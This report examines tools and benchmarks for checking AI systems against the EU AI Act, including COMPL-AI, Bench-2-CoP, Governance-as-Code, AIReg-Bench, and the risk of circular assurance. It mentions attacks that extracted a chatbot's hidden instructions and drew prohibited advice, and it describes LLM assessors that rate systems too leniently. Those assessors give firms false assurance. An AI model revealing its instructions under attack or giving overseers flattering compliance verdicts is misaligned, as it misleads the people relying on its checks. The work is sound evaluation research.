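COMPL-AI, one of the two technical tools among the twelve free checkers, is the most thorough public attempt to get from the Act's text to test results. It comes from ETH Zurich, the Sofia research institute INSAIT and the Zurich company LatticeFlow AI. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) started from the six ethical principles defined in the Act's introductory recitals, grouped the relevant provisions under each, and translated these into technical requirements for LLMs. They then matched the requirements with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

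For Article 15, Guldimann and colleagues measure robustness partly by giving a model exam questions with spelling mistakes, dialect or changed wording and seeing how far its score drops. For cybersecurity, they try prompts written to make the model reveal its hidden instructions or break its rules. The framework's main strength is that a reader can trace each benchmark back to a provision. Its weakest step is using misspelt exam questions to measure "robustness" in a high-risk system. The tests cover only the model in isolation, as the paper openly states. If the CV ranker ran on an LLM, COMPL-AI could test that LLM, but not the ranking that the firm built on top of it or what recruiters do with it. Guldimann and colleagues found nothing to test for the principle of human oversight in a model by itself.

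Each benchmark gives a score between 0 and 1, and the framework takes simple averages because the Act ranks no requirement above another. In 2024, the overall scores of twelve LLMs ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, with GPT-4 Turbo at the top. Developers have since replaced those models, but the scores still show how averaging can inflate a result. GPT-4 Turbo's 0.84 is the mean of five category scores, including 1.00 for privacy and data governance. Every model got full marks on the privacy benchmark because it could not detect memorised personal data in any of them, and scores on the copyright benchmark were nearly as high. Without the privacy and data governance category, GPT-4 Turbo would have scored 0.80. Averaging is also a questionable reading of the law, since a provider cannot make up for weak cybersecurity with low toxicity.

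*Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*, a report on COMPL-AI, describes the framework's scores as relative measures with no proposed compliance thresholds. Guldimann and colleagues add that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software, and they call for standards on how to interpret test results under the Act. The wording of Article 15 gives a further reason not to set a single threshold. If the appropriate level depends on the use, one threshold for a general-purpose LLM would be too strict for some of the systems built on it and too lax for others.

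The researchers did reach firm verdicts on two points. All twelve models scored zero on traceability, because none put the detectable mark on its text that Article 50 requires. The researchers also concluded that no popular model complied even with the non-technical requirements, because developers disclosed too little about training and data. Both verdicts concern something that is either there or not, so neither needed a threshold.

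LatticeFlow AI announced in a press release that COMPL-AI had "flagged critical compliance gaps" in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But without a threshold for compliance, a low score can only show that a model does worse than others. According to Tech Monitor's *LatticeFlow AI introduces EU compliance evaluation framework for generative AI*, the European Commission's spokesperson more cautiously welcomed the project at its launch "as a first step" in translating the Act into technical requirements.

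The team is now rebuilding the tool. In March 2026, the *COMPL-AI* project page, from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, gave a total of 23 benchmarks but listed 27. Nine of these measure general ability, such as mathematics and coding, while fairness and resistance to attack have two each. The list no longer includes any for privacy or copyright. The maintainers plan to cover the EU's code for general-purpose AI, and warn that scores from the old and new versions are not comparable even for the same benchmark. A provider that put its 2024 score in its technical documentation would have to redo the evaluation.

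### How much of the EU's code existing benchmarks cover

Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have their own duties under the Act, and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how they can meet them. The Code lists capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) that matter for "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of these lists popular benchmarks cover.

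They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had an LLM label which, if any, of the Code's 13 capabilities and 9 propensities each one tests. To check the LLM, experts labelled 597 of the questions by hand. The LLM's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

More than 100,000 questions related to the tendency to hallucinate (state false things as fact), about 56,000 to discriminatory bias, and five to autonomy. Five of the 22 categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination with them. Prandi and colleagues then grouped the categories by the Code's four systemic risks.

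| Systemic risk | Coverage, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 1.7% |
| Cyberattacks | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 0.4% |

The 88.2 per cent is much less reassuring than it looks. Prandi and colleagues count hallucination and bias as components of manipulation, and most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a large set of exam questions on which any wrong factual answer counts as a hallucination. The percentage also adds up labels, and one question can have several. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 per cent, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. The other categories have similar weaknesses. Most of the questions on "misalignment with human intent" are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories, and a model can answer them correctly and still ignore its user's instructions.

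The low numbers also depend on which benchmarks the study sampled. The sample leaves out benchmarks that measure only coding accuracy, though coding arguably bears on automated AI research. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers also run tests outside the sample. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, records developer tests of hacking ability that use the benchmarks WMDP Cyber and CyBench. The study therefore shows a gap in six well-known benchmarks as of August 2025, but provides little evidence about what developers test privately.

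Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 of the Code, which requires signatories to make a serious effort to bring out what a model can do, for example by giving it tools, more computing time or extra training. Adding more questions would not be enough, because a model that fails a standard question set may still succeed with that help.

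### Writing the rules as code

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) makes the provider declare the missing number. The framework's 43 checks, mainly on Articles 9 to 15, run automatically around each software release and while the system is in use. Each check passes or fails and leaves a record tied to an article of the Act.

For robustness, the threshold is the higher of two numbers:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)

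The baseline is the robustness the provider claims in its technical documentation, the tolerance is the largest drop it will accept, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. If a provider claims that its system resists 95 per cent of attacks, accepts a drop of 3 points and sets a floor of 90, the system must resist at least 92 per cent. The record contains all three numbers and their sources, so an authority can dispute them more easily than a number hidden in a script.

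The provider still makes the judgement, though. If it had claimed only 91 per cent, the threshold would have fallen to 90, so claiming less makes the test easier to pass. Only the floor limits how far the threshold can fall, and the provider chooses the floor too until a harmonised standard supplies one. The framework also checks that the threshold is not below the floor, but the formula already guarantees this, so the check can only catch a threshold entered by hand.

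Some of the other checks measure something close to the legal requirement, not the requirement itself. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively. For systems that mostly act alone, the framework checks whether staff review a large enough sample of the outputs. At one company, staff reviewed 50 of 12,000 answers a day, and the check found this far too few to detect a 5 per cent deviation in quality with 95 per cent confidence. If that means seeing at least one bad answer when 5 per cent are bad, 59 reviews would be enough. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within 5 percentage points, the company would need about 385. Paul and Nandy do not give the number they required, and reviewing either number of answers would not show that a reviewer could stop a bad one in time.

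The fairness check sends the system requests that differ only in a demographic detail, such as the user's age, and compares eight features of the answers, such as how cautious the advice is. The system passes if no feature shows a statistically significant difference between groups. But a small test often misses a real difference, so a provider that sends fewer requests is more likely to pass. A better check would also set the smallest difference that matters and require enough requests to detect it.

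### What eight known issues can show

Paul and Nandy tested the framework on a chatbot that gives advice in a regulated field and counts as high-risk because it deals with creditworthiness. A team of lawyers and engineers had audited the chatbot by hand in 72 hours and confirmed eight issues. The framework reproduced all eight in 18 hours, including 14 that people spent reviewing the failures it flagged. On a second system, which writes marketing text, it reproduced all four issues from the manual audit.

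The result shows that checks written as code can express real audit findings, and that they would have saved three-quarters of the labour on this system. The company rebuilt the chatbot's document collection every week without reassessing anything, and over six weeks the rate of false statements on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent. The framework detected the first rebuild because the files had changed. An annual audit could easily have missed it, which is a good argument for automation.

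Catching all eight issues is much weaker evidence of how often the framework would miss something. Even if the eight were a random sample of the issues such systems have, a tool that misses 31 per cent of issues would still catch all eight about one time in twenty. The sample wasn't random, because all eight came from one chatbot. Paul and Nandy also don't report whether the people who wrote the checks already knew what the auditors had found. If they did, they could have written checks to catch those eight issues, and the result would be weaker evidence that the framework finds unknown ones.

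The manual audit is also an imperfect standard for judging the framework. If the lawyers and engineers overlooked a ninth issue and the framework did too, their results would still match perfectly. The researchers did not run the checks on a system with no known faults or report how many flags were false alarms.

In all eight issues, the company had failed to do or record something. For example, it had not tested for bias or attacks, had not logged a setting that affects the answers, and had edited prompts without a compliance review. Software is good at detecting missing records. It would be harder to catch a company that had tested for bias on the wrong population and filed a well-organized report. The study includes no such case, although this kind is probably more typical among firms that have bought a compliance tool.

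Attack testing was among the gaps. The researchers' own attacks got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions 23 per cent of the time and to give prohibited advice 8 per cent of the time. Paul and Nandy report that both results failed the declared threshold, but they give neither the threshold nor the baseline behind it, even though their paper is about declaring such numbers.

### Letting an LLM write the rules

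In *Governance-as-Code*, people wrote the rules. In *Code-as-Auditor*, Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 translate each provision of a law into a short program with a condition for when the provision applies, a condition for compliance, and any effect on other provisions. An LLM scored each draft and returned it for revision up to ten times. A much smaller model then answered yes-or-no questions about the facts of a case, and the program used the answers to reach a conclusion.

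The method helps when a law has several conditions that a fluent answer can fail to check separately. In one Korean case, an agency outsourced the processing of 170 million facial images in June 2020 but did not publish the details until October 2021. An LLM reasoning in ordinary text concluded that the agency had complied because it had disclosed the arrangement. The coded version checked the date of disclosure separately and found a violation.

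Kim and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of real violations that a method finds with the share of its reported violations that are real, on a scale up to 100. Code-as-Auditor scored highest on the EU AI Act, with 90.7, and on 406 real decisions by South Korea's privacy regulator, with 55.3. In the Korean cases it found 80 per cent of the violations, but its score implies that more than half of those it reported were not violations. The Korean law has more exceptions and cross-references, so the lower score there may be due as much to the law's complexity as to the use of real cases.

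For a provider that fears a false pass, the share of violations missed is a better guide than the F1 score. On the EU AI Act, Code-as-Auditor missed 15.5 per cent of the violations. The small model missed only 4 per cent when asked directly, but it raised so many false alarms that its F1 was 46.0. A firm whose lawyers have time to check the false alarms might reasonably prefer the direct method.

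How the program treats missing facts is a more serious problem for certification. If the case file does not establish a fact, the program does not find a violation. This is right when a regulator has to prove a breach, as in the Korean cases. In a conformity assessment, the provider has to show that it complies, so a missing bias test should count against the provider. Code written for enforcement would pass the CV ranker because its file was incomplete.

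Kim and colleagues also concede that the revision loop certifies only that a program is well formed, not that it preserves the statute's meaning. One criterion for each draft is that its conditions have yes-or-no answers. A condition about a date easily meets this criterion. "Is the accuracy appropriate?" meets it too, but turning that question into code leaves the whole judgement to whichever model answers it.

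### Self-certifying an emotion-recognition system

In January 2026, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald described in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* how they took a whole system through testing, repair and reassessment. The system reads the facial expressions of people watching an interactive film in an art installation, and the film changes with their emotions. They used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, that covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They assessed only reliability and fairness because they lacked time for other dimensions with a comparable level of risk.

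Testing revealed a fault that the documentation had not shown. The original model chose correctly among four emotions 54 per cent of the time, which seems poor but usable. However, its average confidence was 27 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, so a user could not tell a sound prediction from a lucky one. The researchers rebuilt the model and added data, raising its accuracy to 68 per cent and its confidence to 79 per cent. They concluded that it met the catalogue's requirements on both dimensions.

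The researchers judged reliability against a minimum accuracy of 60 per cent, which the paper does not explain. The increase in confidence is also less clearly an improvement than they suggest. If both averages come from the same images, the new model's confidence is about ten points too high, which a calibration test of the kind Buscemi and colleagues list would count as a fault. The researchers also accepted a gap of nearly 8 points between racial groups. Accuracy for people over seventy was under 46 per cent. They did not correct this because they could find no more training data and old people were not the installation's main audience, though they noted that other uses would require a fix. An authority might accept that reasoning for an art installation, but the catalogue could not be used to decide whether it should.

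Autischer and colleagues state that their result does not establish compliance with the AI Act. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it is not a conformity assessment. A provider would still have to confirm that the intended use is not banned and meet the Act's other requirements, from a quality management system to the declaration of conformity.

Another obstacle, which the paper does not discuss, is that emotion recognition is one of the biometric uses for which a provider would need a notified body if it had to comply today. The law would therefore not have let the researchers certify this system themselves, however well they had done the work.

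### What a test can settle

Most of the Act's requirements are partly testable and partly a matter of judgement. Buscemi and colleagues classified all seven of their checks on human oversight as controls, but software can easily establish one of them, whether the system keeps tamper-evident logs. It is more useful to divide each requirement into facts a test can settle, questions a test can help answer, and those left to human judgement. The table does this for the CV ranker.

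| Requirement | A test can settle | A test can inform | Someone must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Whether the firm updated its risk file after a change | How often a known risk occurs | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Data (Article 10) | Whether the firm has a recorded source for each training CV | How far the training CVs differ from today's applicants | Whether the data are representative enough |
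| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Whether the file has every required part | Whether its descriptions fit the code and test logs | Whether its explanations are adequate |
| Logging (Article 12) | Whether the ranker records each ranking | Whether an investigator could reconstruct a past decision | Whether the logs cover the events that matter |
| Instructions for the deployer (Article 13) | Whether the accuracy figure and its metric appear | How well recruiters understand the text | Whether it leaves out an important limitation |
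| Human oversight (Article 14) | Whether a recruiter can override the ranking | How often recruiters correct a bad ranking | Whether the oversight is effective |
| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity (Article 15) | Whether the ranker reaches a stated figure on a fixed test | How it copes with unusual CVs and attacks | Whether that level is appropriate |

The facts in the second column are easy to check, and automated tools probably check them better than people, who get bored and skip items. A tool's "compliant" verdict therefore often rests on this column, even though a file can have every required part and still describe a ranker that nobody should use. A dispute with an authority would more likely be about the last column.

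There is a good case for turning more of the last column into numbers. Two assessors may disagree about whether 80 per cent is enough, whereas a fixed threshold treats providers alike and lets them know in advance what they must meet. Harmonised standards may eventually set some of these thresholds. A test could then determine whether the CV ranker meets the threshold, but the standards committee would have decided what is appropriate for all hiring tools without having seen this one.

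## How well language models agree with legal experts

No test can settle whether the CV ranker's training data are representative enough, or whether a recruiter's oversight of it is effective, so an assessor has to read what the firm wrote and form an opinion. An LLM can do the same for much less money. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that assessing one AI system can take two and a half days and cost €7,500. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes an LLM tool that checks a system's description against five AI and privacy laws in under two minutes for about $3. The savings are only worthwhile if the LLM's opinions are good, which researchers have mostly tested by comparing them with lawyers' opinions.

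### 120 invented excerpts

Few providers publish their technical documentation, so Marino and colleagues had an LLM write some. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, invented high-risk AI systems for eight uses, including hiring, dismissal, credit scoring, exam monitoring and emergency dispatch. For each system, the model received one article of the Act and wrote the part of the documentation that covers that article. The benchmark uses Articles 9, 10, 12, 14 and 15. It has 120 excerpts, three for each combination of use and article. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and each of the others towards a particular violation.

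One excerpt describes a system that predicts road hazards in a city. Most of its training data came from wealthy central districts. Outlying areas had about 35 per cent of the road network but under 12 per cent of the incident reports, and the system's risk scores for incidents there were 17 per cent lower on average. The provider only partly corrected this and put a warning in the documentation. Article 10 requires sufficiently representative data. The three experts who read the excerpt gave it 2, 3 and 3 on a scale from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). The expert who gave it 2 explained that they had not chosen 1 because Article 10 has few bright lines. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 3.

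Two qualified attorneys, three law graduates and a law student, all specializing in regulation, scored the excerpts. Each excerpt went to three of them, who each had about twenty minutes to score it and write a short justification. The LLMs received the same excerpts and nearly the same instructions, but only the people could look things up.

### Kappa and alpha

Counting how often two raters give the same score is a crude measure of agreement. It treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. It also ignores luck, since two raters who give almost everything a 5 will agree most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa, in the quadratically weighted form that Marino and colleagues used, corrects both faults. It squares the gap between two scores, so a gap of one point counts 1, a gap of two counts 4 and a gap of four counts 16. It then compares the average squared gap with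 the average that would arise if someone shuffled each rater's scores at random among the excerpts:

kappa = 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score matched the middle of the three experts' scores on 72 of the 120 excerpts and was one point off on 41. The published averages imply that it was exactly two points off on the other seven, and that it scored more strictly on five of those. The squared gaps add up to 41 + 28 = 69, or 0.575 per excerpt. Marino and colleagues report a kappa of 0.863, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This implies that randomly shuffling the scores would have produced an average squared gap of about 4.2.

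Gemini 2.5 Pro has a kappa of 0.863, but only 60 per cent of its scores were identical to the legal experts' scores. In *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers set up for their classes, human and AI raters had a lower kappa, 0.806, but gave identical scores 76.7 per cent of the time on a four-point scale. Kappa differs from the percentage of identical scores because it counts near misses as partial agreement and depends on how widely the scores are spread.

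Krippendorff's alpha also compares actual disagreement with chance disagreement. It suits the six experts because it works for any number of raters, even if each has rated only some of the items. Their alpha was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues describe as moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one of whom scored about 0.9 points low on average and the other 0.6 points high. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. The researchers kept them in, which seems right, because a provider can't choose whether a strict or a lenient lawyer will read its file.

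Gemini's agreement with the experts' median score (0.863) can't be fairly compared with the experts' agreement with one another (0.651), because the median of three opinions is steadier than any one of them. Marino and colleagues also ran a better test on 60 excerpts. They removed one expert at a time and checked whether the model's scores were closer to those of the remaining two than the removed expert's had been. Gemini 2.5 Pro could replace any one of the three experts, GPT-5 and Grok 4 could each replace two of them, and the other seven models could replace none.

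### Which way the models erred

The table gives results for seven of the ten models. "More lenient" is the share of excerpts that the model scored as more compliant than the median expert did. For the last column, Marino and colleagues counted scores of 4 and 5 as a pass and the rest as a fail, then calculated an F1 score (maximum 1) for how well each model's passes matched the experts'.

| Model | Kappa | Same score | More lenient | Stricter | Pass/fail F1 |
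|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 0.911 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% | 0.903 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% | 0.860 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 0.846 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% | 0.913 |
| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% | 0.903 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% | 0.736 |

o3 mini, a small OpenAI model, was more lenient than the median expert on more than half of the excerpts and stricter on only two. A firm that used it as its assessor would hear good news far too often. o3 matched the experts' exact scores even less often, but it tended to be too strict, and its passes and fails were much closer to theirs. Kappa can't reveal this difference, because squaring a gap removes its direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the middle of the field on kappa, had the best pass/fail result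 of all.

Marino and colleagues tried to reduce GPT-4o's leniency by asking for "critical" and "harsh but fair" scores. Its average excess over the experts fell from 0.46 points to 0.13, but its kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722, and its typical error grew. The instruction lowered scores without making the model better at finding the excerpts that deserved low ones. When the researchers withheld the text of the article, kappa dropped to 0.654. Changing a model's prompt can therefore affect its agreement with experts about as much as changing the model, so a buyer learns little from the name of the LLM inside a product. Specialist training does not guarantee high agreement either. The larger of two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on legal text reached a kappa of only 0.596.

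PASTA also proved lenient when tested against lawyers. Yang and colleagues paired sections of three model cards (short standard descriptions of AI systems) with 18 articles of the EU AI Act and California's privacy law. Three lawyers and the tool rated how badly each of the 324 pairs conflicted, from 0 to 5. The tool was within one point of the lawyers' median rating 94 per cent of the time. Most pairs had minor violations or none, and on these it matched the lawyers closely, but it tended to underrate serious violations. Yang and colleagues call this pattern conservative and read it as caution, but "lenient" is more accurate because a cautious compliance check would raise the alarm too early.

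### Tests of newer models

Developers have since replaced the models in the table, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better on the same excerpts. They can't do very much better, because the target is the median of three people who disagree, which makes it imprecise. The tests that use 2026 models mostly measure something else.

Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, wrote 110 open questions about the Act, each with a checklist of points that a correct answer must contain. GPT-5.5 covered 95.4 per cent of these points when it could retrieve passages of the Act. Five outside teams also entered assistants they had built for such work, but only two of these assistants beat all the off-the-shelf systems. The weakest answered 63 per cent of the questions fully correctly. Yet 99 per cent of all judgements on professional tone were favourable,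 so a customer could not identify the weak assistants by how they write.

Virgolin and colleagues also repeated the test with a simulated user who objected to every answer. The share of questions that GPT-5.5 with retrieval got fully right fell only from 89.4 to 89.1 per cent. This is reassuring, because Tao and colleagues had found that a chatbot changed its verdict under pressure. One weaker system improved, apparently because the objection prompted it to reconsider a bad answer.

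Answering questions about the AI Act and sorting systems into risk classes are both easier than judging whether a system complies with it. A retrieval-based tool in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) reached F1 scores of 0.87 for prohibited and 0.85 for high-risk cases. Even so, LLMs do not seem to be strong on EU law. In *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of compliance cases from many fields, the leading models DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5 scored 95 to 97 per cent in their best categories and lower on the AI Act, the GDPR and the Data Act.

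*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test, used GPT-6 Astra to turn the Act into specific requirements for two open-source systems, one of which ranks CVs. Five AI ethics experts and Claude Opus 5.5 rated the same 37 requirements. On correctness, Claude and the majority of experts rated all 37 high. A program that always answered "high" would have matched the experts just as well, so the perfect score doesn't show that Claude can tell correct requirements from incorrect ones. On clarity, the experts found two requirements weak, but Claude rated both as clear and agreed with the experts less often than that program would have.

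The experts' alpha for correctness in that study was −0.13, even though 95 per cent of their scores were 4 or 5. When scores vary so little, almost no disagreement is expected by chance, so small differences in how generous the experts are can push alpha below zero. An agreement figure is not very informative unless the cases include plenty of bad ones. AIReg-Bench meets this condition because most of its excerpts were deliberately steered towards a violation.

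### When the experts are wrong

Marino and colleagues could only compare the models with expert opinion, because no court had interpreted the Act and the relevant harmonised standards did not exist. Expert opinion is a defensible substitute for the right answer. A market surveillance authority will employ people with similar training, and a tool that predicts what a typical lawyer would think of a file is useful to a firm that will have to defend it.

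The median hides how much the experts disagreed in some cases, though. For a credit-scoring system under Article 9, the three experts gave scores of 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that answers 5 gets the top score, and a model that answers 1 gets the largest possible penalty even though a trained lawyer gave the same answer. Nobody has established who was right. If the expert who answered 1 had noticed a real flaw that the other two missed, models that also missed it would score higher on the benchmark than models that caught it.

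In the test by Virgolin and colleagues, some answers marked as failures may have been right. One question asks whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for a use in Annex III is high-risk. Under the checklist, only a clear "no" passes and "not necessarily" fails, and the tested systems failed in 45 of 48 judgements. But the Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks never covers a system that profiles people, so "not necessarily" is arguably the better answer. Virgolin and colleagues concede that the criterion may partly reflect the annotator's preference. One author wrote the annotations and another reviewed them.

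Experts and models can also make the same mistakes because they read the same text. Yang and colleagues found that the consistency of their panel rose slightly, from 0.594 to 0.625 (1 is perfect), when they counted PASTA as a fourth rater. They take this as a sign that the tool is a stable rater, but the figure would also rise if the tool repeated the lawyers' most common mistake. Models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another, which limits the value of asking a second model.

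### What the excerpts leave out

The provider in the traffic example documented that its data were skewed, by how much, and how this affected the risk scores. Many real providers would not have measured the effect, and some would have measured it but left it out of the file. Marino and colleagues designed the excerpts this way, instructing GPT-4.1-mini not to produce violations that were errors in the documentation itself, such as "lies or missing details". The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can recognise a flaw that the provider has described. It does not test whether a model can detect an invented bias test or notice that a file never mentions bias.

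Real files have a lot missing. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues' tool searched the documentation of two open-source systems for 44 facts about each, and found six for the CV-ranking system and five for the other. Those projects were not preparing for a conformity assessment, and a commercial provider's file should be much fuller. Still, any tool has to handle missing facts somehow. The program that Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 write counted a missing fact as no violation, and a benchmark whose files have no missing facts can't show which LLMs do the same.

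A file can also look complete but be out of date. The company's risk register for the chatbot that Paul and Nandy examined listed 14 risks, but none covered the model's ability to reason through several regulatory steps. The model had acquired this ability in additional training, and the original model's profile did not mention it. An LLM reading only the register could have missed the omission.

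Because each excerpt deals with one article, the benchmark can't test whether a model notices contradictions between sections. Suppose the CV firm's section on data says that the training CVs came from office jobs in Germany, while its instructions to employers say that the ranker is suitable for warehouse jobs in Spain. Each could pass on its own. The benchmark also omits Articles 11 and 13.

Marino and colleagues interviewed six compliance professionals, separate from the six scorers, who said that assessors may draw on other material through repeated exchanges with the provider. The LLMs got one document and one chance to answer. The professionals also confirmed that technical documentation can be the main evidence, so it was reasonable to test LLMs on it first. Marino and colleagues call the benchmark a starting point and don't claim that a good score, such as 0.863, makes a model ready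 for legal practice.

### How many passes are false

How trustworthy a tool is can depend on who uses it, even when its error rates are known. Suppose 1,000 providers run a tool on their systems, and 200 of the systems are non-compliant. If the tool catches 90 per cent of the non-compliant systems and clears 90 per cent of the compliant ones, it flags 180 non-compliant systems and passes 20. It also passes 720 of the 800 compliant systems and wrongly flags 80. In total 740 systems pass, and 20 of them, or 2.7 per cent, are non-compliant.

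If 500 of the 1,000 systems are non-compliant, the same tool passes 50 of them along with 450 compliant ones, and 10 per cent of its passes are false. In general, if b is the share of systems that are non-compliant, m the share of those that the tool misses, and c the share of compliant systems that it clears, then

share of passes that are false = m × b / (m × b + c × (1 − b))

| Non-compliant systems out of 1,000 | Systems that pass | False passes | Share of passes that are false |
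|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 860 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 200 | 740 | 20 | 2.7% |
| 500 | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 800 | 260 | 80 | 31% |

The tool gives the right verdict 90 per cent of the time in every row, so a vendor could truthfully advertise "90 per cent accuracy" to all these customer groups. An employer choosing a CV ranker wants the figure in the last column, but no one can calculate it from the tool's test results without also estimating how many systems are non-compliant.

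*CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for LLM agents that handle customer service under process rules, reports real figures close to those in the bottom row. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and an expert judged the same 120 records of an agent's work. The model caught 83 of the 93 failures the expert found, or 89 per cent, which is nearly the rate in the invented example. But because most of the records were failures, the model passed only 33, and 10 of those passes were false. The rules concerned customer service, not AI law, and the figures rest on one expert's view. The researchers also used these records to refine the model's instructions, so it could perform worse on new records.

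Nobody knows what share of high-risk AI systems would fail an assessment against Articles 9 to 15 today. It is probably large, because the high-risk rules do not apply for another year and there is no harmonised standard yet for meeting these articles. Firms that buy a compliance tool may be more careful than average, which would lower the share, or they may buy it because they have no compliance staff. If most systems would fail, 10 or 30 per cent is a more realistic figure for false passes than 2.7. As more providers comply, the tool's passes will become more trustworthy even if the software does not change.

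### When one system must meet many articles

So far each system has had a single verdict, but a high-risk system has to meet every article that applies to it, and a tool can misjudge any of them. Suppose the CV ranker fully complies with Articles 9 to 15, and a tool judges each of the seven articles correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The chance that the tool clears the ranker on all seven is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. At that rate, more than half of fully compliant systems would get at least one false alarm.

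Requiring a system to pass on all seven articles gives no extra protection against a single breach once firms review the alarms. Before the review, a system that breaches one article passes only about 5 per cent of the time, because the tool has to miss the breach and also clear the other six articles. Firms then investigate each alarm, find that most are mistaken, and mark them as resolved. The missed breach raised no alarm, so it remains, and the chance of a false pass goes back up to 10 per cent.

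The risk of a wrong declaration rises further if the system has several faults. If a system breaches three articles, the tool finds all three breaches 73 per cent of the time. A firm that repairs exactly what the tool reports therefore has a 27 per cent chance of signing a declaration for a system that still breaches the Act. Among 200 such firms, about 54 would do so, compared with 20 in the calculation with a single verdict.

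Checking compliance with a single legal article can involve many questions. The checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) splits the duty to keep technical documentation into many questions, from how often the provider reviews the file to which software versions the system needs. If an assessment consisted of 50 such questions, a tool with a 99 per cent chance of answering each one correctly would still have about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong, assuming its errors were independent.

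These figures assume independent errors, but real errors often cluster. A model that misunderstands what the CV ranker is for could get data, oversight and accuracy wrong at once, and more systems would then have no errors than the multiplication predicts. Virgolin and colleagues' results suggest that the assumption is roughly right for questions about the law. Their questions had an average of about 2.6 criteria, and GPT-5.5 with retrieval met 95.4 per cent of the criteria. If its errors were independent, it would get about 88 per cent of questions fully right, and it got 89.4 per cent. Across all the systems, answers to questions that the annotator had labelled hard failed nearly twice as often as answers to easy ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of criteria.

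## When one AI checks another: circular assurance

A vendor's claim that its tool misses one non-compliant system in ten holds only for systems with the usual mix of faults, which a customer's system may not have. Suppose the firm behind the CV ranker writes its software with a coding agent, drafts the technical documentation with an LLM, and then buys a compliance tool that also runs on an LLM. The first two models have probably caught the obvious faults. The remaining faults are ones that two similar models missed, so the tool's miss rate could be much higher than one in ten.

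Assurance is circular when the check depends on the same model, data, evidence or party as the thing checked. Conflicts of interest come from depending on the same party, and they can undermine any check, human or automated. The other kinds of dependence would remain even if everyone involved were honest.

### How a check becomes circular

The plainest case of circular assurance is a checker that runs on the same model as the system it checks. Suppose the CV ranker runs on an OpenAI model that gives lower scores to applicants with a gap of several years between jobs. The firm asks EU AI Act Insight, a custom version of ChatGPT, whether its ranking criteria are fair. A model that penalizes gaps when it ranks CVs will probably also accept the penalty as fair, although the penalty mostly hurts women who have raised children. This can happen even if the ranker is an ordinary classifier. If the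 firm had an LLM write the bias test, a checker that runs on the same LLM can miss whatever the test misses.

Models from different companies can be trained on the same data. Until July 2026, most writing about the Act gave August 2026 as the start of the main high-risk rules. An LLM trained on that writing could plan the firm's compliance work around the old date, and another company's LLM could approve the plan because it had learned the same date.

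A firm may also use the same benchmark to build a system and to check it. Suppose the firm trains twenty versions of the ranker, tests each on the same 500 suitable applicants and keeps the best. If every version really finds 80 per cent of suitable applicants, chance will still move the scores by a couple of points, and the best of the twenty will score about 83 per cent. A tool that accepts this score as evidence of accuracy would overstate the ranker's performance by about three points. Testing the chosen version on applications that played no part in the choice would give an unbiased figure.

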